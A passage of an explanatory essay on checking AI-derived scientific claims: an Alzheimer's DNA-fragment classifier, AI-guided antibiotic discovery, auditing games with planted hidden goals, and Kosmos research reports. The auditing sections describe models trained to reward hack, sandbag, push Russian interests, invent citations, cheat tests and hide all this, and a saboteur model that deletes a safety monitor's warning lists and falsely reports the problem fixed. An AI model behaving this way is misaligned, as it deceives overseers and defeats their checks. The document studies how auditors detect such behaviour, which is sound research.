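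Differences between sites pose a similar problem. A quirk found only in the first study's samples shouldn't help a classifier in the second, so the result of 0.78 is evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on one. But OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing, so both cohorts come from the same city. Goodfire acknowledges that its samples cover a limited range of people and places. Samples from a hospital in another country would provide a much more independent test.

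Some confounders would remain after that test because they accompany the disease everywhere. People with Alzheimer's are more likely to take certain drugs and to carry a gene variant called APOE ε4. According to *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, some differences in the methylation of cell-free DNA between patients and healthy people appear to depend on this variant. If the variant also affected fragment length, the classifier could partly be detecting a genetic risk that people have from birth. The marker would then predict diagnosis across cohorts without measuring the disease. Researchers would have to compare patients and healthy people with the same variant, and patients who do and don't take the drugs.

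Goodfire tested whether its final classifier responds to brain disease in general by running it on Parkinson's data. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62, which is close to guessing. This suggests the classifier isn't detecting a signal that all degenerative brain diseases share. But something about those samples might also have stopped it from working at all. Including Alzheimer's patients in the same set would have distinguished the two explanations. The test also leaves open whether the classifier responds to other illnesses, such as cancer, which researchers already look for using DNA fragment lengths.

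### From prediction to biology

Goodfire offers some evidence that the marker reflects the disease itself. Measures of fragments shorter than 147 base pairs were overrepresented among the eleven, which fits the idea that disease disturbs how DNA is packed and leaves shortened pieces. Several of the chosen regions also lie within 10,000 base pairs of genes with a known or plausible link to Alzheimer's.

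The nearby genes are weaker evidence than they seem. All 354 regions came from cell types that the researchers had selected as relevant to the disease, so a random subset might also be near plausible genes. Drawing many random sets from the 354 and counting the Alzheimer's genes near each would show whether the actual set is unusual by comparison.

It is also unclear which cells the short fragments came from. Every cell contains the regions whose methylation is distinctive in neurons, and according to *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, only a small part of the cell-free DNA in blood comes from the brain. A difference in a "neuronal" region could therefore come mostly from blood cells.

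Work on other biological models is another reason for caution. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) examined two models trained on gene activity in single cells. Between 29 and 59 per cent of the components matched entries in databases of known biology, but there was little sign that the models had learned which genes control which. Goodfire accepts that establishing a mechanism would take experiments beyond its study. Laboratory experiments, such as disturbing DNA packing in cells and measuring the fragments they release, would provide stronger evidence than any further correlation in patients.

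### Who has checked the result

The companies that developed the model and the interpretability tools also ran the tests and reported the results. Web, news and preprint searches up to October 2026 found no outside replication or detailed criticism of the fragment-length marker. A later paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, but its abstract doesn't mention Alzheimer's.

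Goodfire calls the work an "early proof-of-concept" in its technical account. But on its life sciences page, it calls the work "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model, and says the classifier was "validated on an independent cohort". That cohort is the same 25 people. Goodfire also says validation in larger cohorts is under way and a publication will follow.

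GEN reports that Prima Mente is running Pleiades in a clinical study, SANDBOX, at 15 sites in the UK. Scoring the eleven measurements separately at each site would test the rule and how sensitive it is to local handling, but neither company has announced such an analysis.

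## Antibiotics whose predicted properties were tested in the laboratory

Goodfire could test its Alzheimer's marker on an independent cohort of only 25 people, and differences in how clinics handled the blood might still explain the result. Claims about antibiotics are easier to test because many bacteria divide in under an hour and researchers can intervene in their growth instead of only observing it. They can add a compound to some cultures, keep everything else the same, and conclude that the compound killed the bacteria if only the treated cultures die. They can also alter a single gene and keep everything else the same.

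Two studies used laboratory experiments to check AI models' predictions about antibiotics. In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Wong and colleagues predicted which compounds would stop bacteria from growing and which part of each molecule was responsible. In *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic* (2025), Catacutan, Tran and colleagues used a model to predict which bacterial protein a new drug acts on.

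### Scoring 12 million compounds

Wong's team first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory on *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin and blood infections. Of these, 512 (1.3 per cent) cut the bacterium's growth by at least 80 per cent. The team also tested whether each compound harmed human liver, muscle and lung cells, then trained neural networks to predict these results from a compound's structure.

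A *graph neural network* treats a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. Each atom starts with a few numbers that describe properties such as its element and charge. The network passes information along the bonds in several rounds, after which each atom's numbers also reflect its surroundings. It then combines the numbers for the whole molecule and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the molecule is to have the property being predicted.

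The team scored 12,076,365 compounds with several networks and averaged the results. Testing that many in the laboratory would have taken about 307 more screens the size of the first. The team looked for compounds with a high score for antibacterial activity and low scores for toxicity, and excluded those that closely resembled known antibiotics.

### Finding the part responsible for a score

A chemist can't tell from a molecule's high score what to look for in other molecules, so the researchers searched the best candidates for a *rationale*, a small piece of the molecule that still gets a high score by itself.

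The researchers used a tree search, broadly like the one AlphaZero uses to explore moves. It starts from the whole molecule, removes an outer bond or ring, and scores what is left. It then tries further removals, spending more time on sequences that keep the score high. Suppose a molecule scores 0.8, and removing a side chain lowers the score to 0.78, while removing a particular ring lowers it to 0.1. The search would then drop the side chain and keep the ring as part of the rationale.

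A rationale is a claim about the model. It shares a weakness with attribution, which has to assume something about the features it hides. The networks learned from whole molecules, so a piece with its outer parts cut off may be unlike anything in the training data, and its score may mean little.

Wong and colleagues derived a testable prediction from their rationales. If a certain piece makes a molecule antibacterial, other molecules that contain it should tend to be antibacterial too. These molecules would form a *structural class*, which is more useful to chemists than a single compound because it lets them vary the rest of the molecule to make it safer or more potent.

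### What 283 tests showed

The team tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Compounds in the classes that the rationales had picked out were more likely to work against *S. aureus* than the other compounds tested. One class worked against two kinds of bacteria that resist standard drugs, methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci. The bacteria did not readily become resistant to it, and it reduced the number of MRSA bacteria in mice with skin or deep thigh infections.

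Wong's team found one promising class of compounds in 283 model-guided tests, while Catacutan and colleagues found one promising drug by testing 10,747 compounds without a model to choose them. This 38-fold difference is a poor measure of the two searches' relative efficiency because they used different bacteria. Catacutan's team was looking for a drug against *E. coli*, which has an extra outer membrane that keeps many compounds out. The 283 also leaves out the 39,312 compounds that Wong's team had to test before they had a model. If those count, the model-guided search needed more laboratory tests than the ordinary one. Its advantage comes later, because the same networks can score another million compounds with almost no extra effort.

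The 1.3 per cent hit rate in Wong's first screen isn't a fair baseline either, because that collection included many known antibiotics, which the team avoided when choosing what to test next. To measure how much the model helps, researchers would apply the same novelty filter to the same 12 million compounds, test a random sample of those that remain, and count hits in the same way.

The success of the class supports the claim that these compounds kill bacteria, but it is weaker evidence that the rationale is the reason. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds work by disrupting the *proton motive force*. Bacteria keep more protons on one side of their membrane than on the other, and use the difference to make ATP, the molecule that stores energy for the cell. The compounds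 collapse this difference without substantially damaging human membranes. A rationale identifies a piece of a molecule and doesn't mention protons or membranes. People worked out the mechanism from further experiments.

Chemists can test a rationale more directly by editing the molecule. If the rationale is right, the activity should disappear when they alter only the piece it identifies and survive when they alter only the rest. Even if both tests succeed, the network may have responded to another property of the piece. For example, a compound that attacks membranes probably has to dissolve in fat, and a network that had learned only to favour fat-soluble compounds might pick out a piece that makes a molecule more soluble in fat. Chemists who relied on the rationale would then miss other fat-soluble pieces that work just as well.

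### What makes a test severe

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory gains support only from *severe tests*, which it would probably fail if it were false. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions and 100 of them are true. An experiment gives a positive result for 90 per cent of the true predictions and 1 per cent of the false ones. That makes 90 true positives and 9 false ones, so a prediction that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being true. If the same share of true predictions passed but half of the false ones did too, there would be 450 false positives, and the chance would be only 17 per cent.

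The prediction also has to be made before the result is known. A researcher who sees the result first can nearly always find an explanation that fits it, and that result can't then prove the explanation wrong. Wong's networks scored the compounds before the team tested them, so a high-scoring compound that showed no antibiotic activity counted as a failed prediction.

As with other independent tests, the people who measure the result don't need to understand the model. A culture turns cloudy if bacteria grow in it and stays clear otherwise, whatever score the networks gave the compound.

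### A prediction about where a drug acts

Catacutan and colleagues wanted a drug for Crohn's disease, which inflames the gut. Many patients carry a type of *E. coli* that clings to and invades the gut lining. Most antibiotics also kill harmless gut bacteria, which makes room for drug-resistant ones. From the 10,747 compounds, the team identified enterololin, which acts mainly on *E. coli* and its relatives.

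The researchers then had to find out how the antibiotic, enterololin, works. They used DiffDock, a model that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein by starting from a rough guess at the molecule's position and refining it step by step. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria*, an account from the laboratory that developed DiffDock, reports that the model predicted enterololin binds to LolCDE. This group of proteins moves *lipoproteins* (proteins with fatty chains attached) out of the bacterium's inner membrane. Bacteria need lipoproteins to build their outer membrane, so they die if this transport stops.

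MIT CSAIL presents the prediction as the starting point for the experiments, but *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026), a review of drugs that act on this system, says the team already suspected lipoprotein transport and used docking to test the idea. That suspicion would have been reasonable, because in 2023 the same laboratory had found another antibiotic, abaucin, that disrupts lipoprotein transport in a different species. The abstract by Catacutan and colleagues credits both deep learning and the newer drug's molecular substructure with guiding the search for its mechanism.

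The order matters little for the claim that enterololin acts on LolCDE, because the later experiments could have refuted that claim wherever it came from. It matters more for the claim that DiffDock can find a drug's target. A docking model needs a protein to dock into, so its output depends on which proteins people give it. Picking the right protein out of hundreds would be much more impressive than confirming one that chemists already suspected.

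### Experiments that could have refuted it

The team first looked for bacteria that could survive the drug. Among billions of bacteria, a few carry a mutation that protects them, and sequencing their DNA shows which gene has changed. If enterololin works by blocking LolCDE, many of these mutations should be in the genes for LolCDE, since a small change in a protein's shape can stop a drug from binding. Mutations concentrated in the gene for an unrelated essential protein would have been strong evidence against the prediction.

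Catacutan and colleagues found most of the resistance mutations in *lolC* and *lolE*. *E. coli* has over 4,000 genes, so a random mutation would hit one of these two less than once in 2,000 times. Bacteria also often resist drugs by changing the pumps that expel them or the channels that let them in, but those changes are in other genes. Resistance appeared in roughly one in 10 million to one in 100 million cells, which Gartrell and colleagues say is similar to the rate for other antibiotics with a single protein target.

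This was probably the most severe of the tests, but it is stronger evidence for the general target than for the exact binding site. MIT CSAIL says that the mutations were "precisely where DiffDock had predicted", but according to Gartrell and colleagues, the most probable position was inside LolE, where lipoproteins bind, and mutations also appeared in LolC. A mutation in LolC could alter the shape of neighbouring LolE, so these mutations neither contradict nor confirm the predicted site. A detailed image of the drug attached to the protein would confirm it.

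The researchers also used RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is, to compare bacteria with and without the drug. A cell whose lipoprotein transport has failed should turn on the genes that deal with damage to its outer layers. If the drug had instead triggered the response to broken DNA, for example, that would have been evidence against the prediction. MIT CSAIL reports that the changes in gene activity pointed to lipoprotein transport.

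RNA sequencing can identify the process a drug disrupts more easily than the protein the drug acts on. Gartrell and colleagues give the example of lolamicin, another drug that acts on LolCDE. It causes much the same changes in bacteria as globomycin, which blocks a protein that prepares lipoproteins before LolCDE moves them. If enterololin acted on that earlier protein, the RNA results might look about the same, but the mutations make that target less likely.

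In another experiment, the team used CRISPR, a gene-targeting tool, to make bacteria produce less LolCDE. The usual reasoning is that a cell with less of a drug's target has less to spare, so a smaller dose should stop it. If these bacteria were no more sensitive to enterololin than normal ones, that would be evidence against DiffDock's prediction. MIT CSAIL lists this experiment among those that agreed with the prediction, but gives no figures.

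The same result could also occur if bacteria with less LolCDE build a poorer outer membrane, which may let more of the drug leak in, whatever its target. This is a serious possibility for enterololin because the outer membrane is its main obstacle. Alone, the drug stops the Crohn's strain of *E. coli* at 16 micrograms per millilitre. Combined with SPR741, a compound that opens the outer membrane, it needs only about 0.03. (A table in the review by Gartrell and colleagues gives a tenth of that, but their text and the 1,024-fold drop they report fit 0.03.) Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same weakened bacteria an unrelated antibiotic that the outer membrane normally keeps out. If the bacteria became equally sensitive to that antibiotic, leakage would be the better explanation.

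### Which bacteria the drug stops

The predicted target also affects which species should be sensitive. *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a cause of hospital infections, has a different version of the transporter, in which two copies of one protein, LolF, replace LolC and LolE. Gartrell and colleagues collect the lowest concentrations that stopped each species from growing.

| Species | Transporter | Enterololin alone (micrograms per ml) | With SPR741 |
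|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli*, Crohn's strain | LolCDE | 16 | 0.03 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | LolCDE | 16 | not given |
| *Serratia marcescens* | LolCDE | not given | 16 to 32 |
| *A. baumannii* | LolF version | over 128 | over 32 |

*A. baumannii* is hard to inhibit with enterololin, as the prediction implies. *S. marcescens* is moderately sensitive even though it belongs to a different family from *E. coli*, which counts against describing enterololin as a drug for one family only. Gartrell and colleagues think the drug's range depends on how similar a species' transporter, LolCDE, is to the one in *E. coli*. Yet *S. marcescens* has LolCDE and still needs at least 500 times as much of the drug, a difference they say is currently hard to explain. SPR741 may not open the outer membrane of *S. marcescens*, because it is related to the antibiotic polymyxin B, which the species naturally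 resists.

In mice, enterololin together with SPR741 suppressed the *E. coli* infection and left most of the other gut bacteria in place. MIT CSAIL adds that the mice recovered faster than mice given vancomycin. Because vancomycin does little against *E. coli*, it is a weak comparison for curing the infection, but it is a useful one for harm to other gut bacteria. The mouse results show that the drug works at this stage but give almost no evidence of how it works, since a drug that killed *E. coli* through some other protein could have cured the mice just as well.

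None of these experiments shows enterololin binding to its target. Researchers tested for binding more directly with fendiline, a heart drug that also affects lipoprotein transport. They attached a chemical group to the drug that bonds to nearby proteins when exposed to light, isolated what it had bonded to, and found LolF. Gartrell and colleagues describe no such experiment for enterololin. Two of them worked on fendiline, so they have an interest in the comparison. The evidence on enterololin is still good, because the mutations, the RNA and the CRISPR experiment have different weaknesses, and all three would be unlikely to point to lipoprotein transport if the drug acted elsewhere.

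### The predictions that nobody tested

Wong's team chose its compounds largely because they had promising scores. This is sensible for finding a drug, but it doesn't show how many good antibiotics the model missed. Almost all of the 12 million compounds remain untested, and some of those with low scores may be excellent antibiotics. If the networks systematically give low scores to a kind of effective molecule that was rare among the 39,312 training compounds, testing only high scorers won't reveal the error. Testing a random sample of low scorers would help, but if only one in 1,000 of them worked, 283 tests would have about a three in four chance of finding none.

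The enterololin study has a similar gap because it reports only one drug and one correct prediction. Estimating how often DiffDock predicts the right target for a new antibiotic requires counting all the drugs people have tried it on, including any whose predictions failed and went unpublished. A laboratory that tried ten drugs and published only the one success could report the same result. A fair estimate would need a list of drugs chosen beforehand, with DiffDock's prediction for each recorded before anyone knew the target.

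Both studies also ended well before human trials. According to Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, about 90 per cent of candidates in traditional drug development fail before or during the first phase of human trials, because they are toxic or don't work. Stokes led the enterololin study, and his company has licensed the drug. He said in October 2025 that the drug could be ready for human trials within three years.

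### One hundred seconds and six months

Dillon (2025) reports in *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD*, a McMaster University article, that DiffDock made the prediction in 100 seconds and that the experiments to check it took six months and cost $60,000. Stokes says that a thorough study of how a drug works can otherwise take up to two years and cost around $2 million.

Those figures suggest a large saving, but they compare one actual study with an estimate of what such studies can take, and nobody investigated enterololin without the prediction. Some of the saving may also come from what the laboratory had already learned about lipoprotein transport from studying abaucin. If the prediction had been wrong, the team would have spent part of those months on the wrong protein before starting again.

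Stokes's team used the AI's prediction to decide where to start, but it still did all of its standard tests. "We can't just assume that these AI models are totally right," Stokes told Dillon.

At 100 seconds each, one computer could make about 158,000 such predictions in the six months it took to check this one. Checking them all at $60,000 each would cost about $9.5 billion. Cheaper experiments would lower that figure, but much depends on the kind of claim being checked. Testing whether a compound stops bacteria from growing takes a night, and Wong's team could check hundreds of compounds. Catacutan's team needed half a year to find out why a single drug stops bacteria from growing.

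## Hidden objectives planted in a model to test the auditors' methods

Catacutan's team spent six months checking one of DiffDock's predictions, but the result gives little reason to believe or doubt its next one. Checking a single claim is *verification*. *Validation* means finding out how often the method behind the claim is right, which requires many cases where somebody already knows the answer.

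Researchers can create their own test cases for auditing methods by planting a fact, such as a secret goal, in an AI model. The fact then serves as *planted ground truth*, a known answer against which researchers can check the auditors' findings.

### Sound methods and true claims

A claim can be true or false whether or not the method behind it is sound. Google's model Gemma once explained a short program that picks random numbers and got the range wrong, giving 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trace the mistake to two names in the program, "max" and "min", which suggest a range. When they replaced the names with "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers, down from 26. Changing one thing and repeating the test is a sound method, and here it led to a true claim.

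The same method can mislead. If an investigator deletes a sentence from a prompt and the model's behaviour changes only because the prompt is shorter, the investigator would wrongly attribute the change to the sentence's content. Karvonen and colleagues filter out edits that change several things at once, but they still expect many of their written explanations to be partly wrong.

Saliency maps, which shade the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output, are a good example of an unsound method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites research in which the maps still looked plausible after researchers had replaced the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with random ones. If a map outlines the dog in a photograph regardless of what the network has learned, it is right only by luck when the network recognises dogs by their shape, and misleading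 when the network relies on the grass behind them.

### A model with a secret goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed an *auditing game* to test auditing methods. One team trains a model with a known flaw, and other teams look for the flaw without being told what it is. Their model's hidden objective was *reward hacking*, which meant pursuing high scores from the system that grades answers during training, even when the high-scoring answers were not what its trainers wanted. They also trained the model to conceal this objective so that the auditors could not discover it just by asking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

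With only four teams, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 19 to 99 per cent. The same people cannot repeat the test to narrow it, because they now know the answer, and there are few other experts to recruit.

AI agents can repeat an audit from scratch as often as researchers like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that played the same auditing game using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data. In one example, the agent used an interpretability tool to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

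The agent won 13 per cent of its games, partly because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Four independent attempts, each with a 13 per cent chance of success, would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time. Pooling many agents therefore did about as well as making four independent attempts and having a judge who always recognised a correct answer. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agent, so both rates may be too high. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning, but an outside auditor usually has no access to a company's training data.

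Another game was about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used ten models but only one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising after the game, when the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. The paper warns that this is weak evidence that they would have worked for auditors who didn't know.

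### Fifty-six models to audit

AuditBench is a larger collection of test models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, one in each copy. One copy favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways. Some copies of the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that describe the behaviour, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues. The team then trained the copies not to confess. The weaker training used only answers with the confession edited out, while the stronger training also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

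The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under test, and in most runs it also had one other tool. At the end of each run it listed ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The auditor ran 16 times with each tool on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
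|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal numbers to make it more honest | 22.3% |

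The three best tools don't look at the model's internal numbers. Having the model write the user's messages exposed one copy that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The copy wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up on this clue.

Tools that use a model's internal numbers raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3 per cent on document-trained models with the weaker training to 22.2 per cent on conversation-trained models with the stronger training. Researchers who tested their tools only on the first group would have greatly overestimated how well the tools worked on the second.

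The results also depend on who uses the tool. The agent never tried a basic version of text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. For a copy that cheats on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, a sparse autoencoder found components related to the format of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A more capable agent might have done better with the same evidence, so a low score doesn't prove that a tool is useless.

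AuditBench measures correct detections much better than false alarms. If the ten guesses are all different, at least nine are wrong about the planted behaviour even in a successful run. (Some of those nine may still be true, since Llama had quirks of its own before the training.) The judge has the right answer to compare the guesses with, but a real auditor would have to investigate all ten. Every model in the collection has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model without any.

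### Including innocent models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. When a user asked one saboteur to repair a crashed safety monitor, it deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was fixed.

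Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the five models. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each innocent model.

Coin tosses would get all five models right only once in 32 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But it is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly accuses half of all innocent models would still clear both innocent models here a quarter of the time. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide.

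Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but the averages didn't reveal it, partly because the innocent models also behaved oddly at times. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the comparison had been with the ordinary public version of Claude, which misbehaves less. Whether an auditing method passes a test can therefore depend on which innocent models researchers use for comparison.

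### How often a reported finding is true

Suppose, as in the example of severe tests, that 100 of 1,000 possible claims are true. The auditors' method reports 80 per cent of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones, so it produces 80 true findings and 45 false ones. A reported finding then has a 64 per cent chance of being true. If the method reports 20 per cent of the false claims instead, it produces 180 false findings, and the chance drops to 31 per cent.

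Improving the hit rate can't make up for a high false-alarm rate. If a method reported every true claim but also 20 per cent of the false ones, only 36 per cent of the claims it reported would be true. The false-alarm rate has more influence because there are nine false claims for every true one. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were true, even the method with 5 per cent false alarms would produce reports that were true just 14 per cent of the time. Hidden goals may well be that rare in real models, so it is a serious gap that most auditing games include no models without them.

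### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

An easy way to check a method for false alarms is to apply it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any finding that it has learned something is false.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, the kind of network Goodfire used on Pleiades. If a language model represents a *token* (a word or part of a word) with 1,000 numbers, an autoencoder with the paper's settings turns these into 64,000 components, of which only 32 can be active. It is trained to rebuild the original 1,000 numbers from those 32 as accurately as possible.

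People can't describe tens of thousands of components by hand, so another language model reads passages in which a component is active and writes a description, such as "words about rain". A model then sees passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the marks are in the right places. If it is usually right, the description scores highly.

Heap and colleagues compared Pythia, a family of language models, with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In the largest version, the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model, but in the smallest, they scored lower for the random copies. Scores fell to the level of guessing only when the researchers gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared.

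This suggests why random networks do so well. Even a random network produces similar numbers each time a rare word such as "serendipitous" appears. An autoencoder can devote a component to that word, and the description "the word serendipitous" will be accurate. But the description comes from the text, so it doesn't show what the network learned. The same comparison with a random network would be useful for the Alzheimer's model, since even a random network might react differently to long and short fragments of DNA.

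If high scores are equally common for trained and random networks, a high score is no evidence of learning. In the calculation above, the hit and false-alarm rates would be equal, so a claim with a 10 per cent chance of being true would stay at 10 per cent. But Heap and colleagues make clear that the result doesn't mean autoencoders find nothing in trained models. In the later layers of trained models, components responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they mostly responded to only one or a few. The descriptions' scores didn't reflect this difference.

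*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a broader argument. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance.

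The paper repeats the mistake on purpose with a random version of BERT, an older language model from Google. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and finds many internal measurements that correlate with whether the review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations. A probe trained on the same network also predicts the reviewers' opinions better than chance, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to judge reviews. The network still produces different numbers for "wonderful" and "awful", and the probe learns which numbers go with praise.

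The proposed remedy is to run the same method on random networks and check whether the trained network's result stands out. The chance of it beating all 20 of 20 random networks by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. According to the paper, applying this test to probes removes some false discoveries and makes other effects much smaller.

The paper acknowledges that passing the test proves little, because several incompatible explanations can all do better on the trained network. Suppose either of two parts of a network can produce an answer alone. A researcher who disables one part sees no change, because the other takes over, and wrongly concludes that the first part does nothing. Many equally simple explanations can also fit, so choosing the simplest, as some researchers would, may not narrow them to one. The paper recommends more targeted experiments and, where these don't settle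 the matter, reporting every explanation that still fits.

### Knowledge that nobody planted

Even a method that finds planted facts and passes the random-network test may fail on what a model has learned during ordinary training. Planting a fact usually involves brief training on one subject, which can leave unusually clear traces. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models that answer questions about another model's internal numbers, and reports that they beat other interpretability tools at uncovering planted secrets, such as a word that a model has learned never to say. Karvonen and colleagues say a good strategy is to look for concepts that are active inside the model but appear nowhere in the conversation, which works because the planted word is out of place.

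Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools also help with behaviour that nobody planted. They collected unexpected answers from ordinary models, such as Gemma's mistake about random numbers, and measured how each answer changed when they edited the prompt. An AI agent had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it saw only the conversation, and in others it could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes the model's internal numbers in ordinary language.

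None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for both models studied and for agents from three companies, and a night of automated tuning didn't change it. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The output of the tool that writes descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that really mattered.

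This is good evidence against assuming that success on planted facts carries over, but the two kinds of test also involve different types of question. In the planted tests, the task is to find what a model is hiding, and the answer isn't in the conversation. Here the agent had to say which part of a visible prompt caused a visible answer, so it could already get far by reading carefully. To separate the effect of planting from the effect of the question type, researchers could plant a behaviour that depends on a feature of the prompt and ask the agent to predict the effect of editing the prompt. If the tools still didn't help, the type of question would be the likelier cause.

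Planted facts are also ones that people already understand. A judge can compare an auditor's guess with the correct answer only because the answer fits in a sentence. Some of the most interesting knowledge in a model, such as the concepts grandmasters tried to learn from AlphaZero, may have no such description. A tool that produces English descriptions could do very well on planted behaviours and still miss such knowledge.

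The case for planted tests is that the alternatives are worse. Karvonen and colleagues defend artificial tests, including their own, by arguing that researchers most need interpretability tools where nothing else can check the answer, and nobody can score the tools in those cases. If a tool fails where the answer is known, people have little reason to trust it where the answer is unknown. Success is weaker evidence, but it is stronger if the tool succeeds across many ways of planting a fact. On AuditBench, the tools that use a model's internal numbers don't succeed that consistently.

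### When to test the claim and when to test the method

A strong independent test can make up for a poor method, and a claim that passes the test can be believed without validating the method. For example, 31 per cent of the 260 findings from the method with 20 per cent false alarms are true. If a laboratory tested all 260 with an experiment that passes 90 per cent of true claims and 5 per cent of false ones, 72 true claims and 9 false ones would pass. A claim that passed would therefore have an 89 per cent chance of being true.

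Validation would still save money. The method with 5 per cent false alarms finds the same 80 true claims but sends only 125 claims to the laboratory. Checking how enterololin works cost $60,000, and at that price the laboratory tests would cost $7.5 million instead of $15.6 million. The method's record also matters more when the test is weak, as in the Alzheimer's study, which had 25 people.

Many researchers use interpretability tools only to suggest hypotheses, which they then test in other ways. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian, and a tool pointed to faulty training data where someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can check for such pairs without trusting the tool. But a confirmed hypothesis doesn't show that the tool was needed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at this case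 and three others from the same study and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behaviour.

Other claims have no independent test. For example, Anthropic has used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Asking the model won't settle whether it does, and researchers don't know what change to the prompt would settle it. They can only plant similar suspicions in test models, measure how often the tools find them, and hope that real suspicions resemble the planted ones.

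The claim that a model has no hidden goal also depends almost entirely on the audit method, because there is no finding to test. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal, and auditors detect 80 per cent of these goals but raise false alarms on 5 per cent of the models without one. If they report nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If they detect only 22 per cent of hidden goals, the average on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls to just over 8 per cent.

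## Kosmos research reports, checked one statement at a time

A hidden goal can be stated in one sentence, so a judge can tell at once whether an auditor has found it. Research reports by Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, are harder to check because they usually contain three or four discoveries, each argued for in about 25 claims. One report on mouse brains combines statistics, chemistry from published papers and a theory of how cold protects tissue, so few scientists could judge all of it.

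Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, measured the accuracy of such reports by having scientists check individual statements, and the scientists accepted 79.4 per cent of them. That figure is fairly good evidence about the statements but much weaker evidence about the conclusions that people would act on.

### From a question to a report

A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and an open-ended question. Kosmos works in cycles of up to ten tasks each. In some tasks, AI agents write and run code to analyse the data, and in others, they find and read papers. Kosmos keeps summaries of the results in a shared record, the *world model*, and uses it to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, in which the agents run 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

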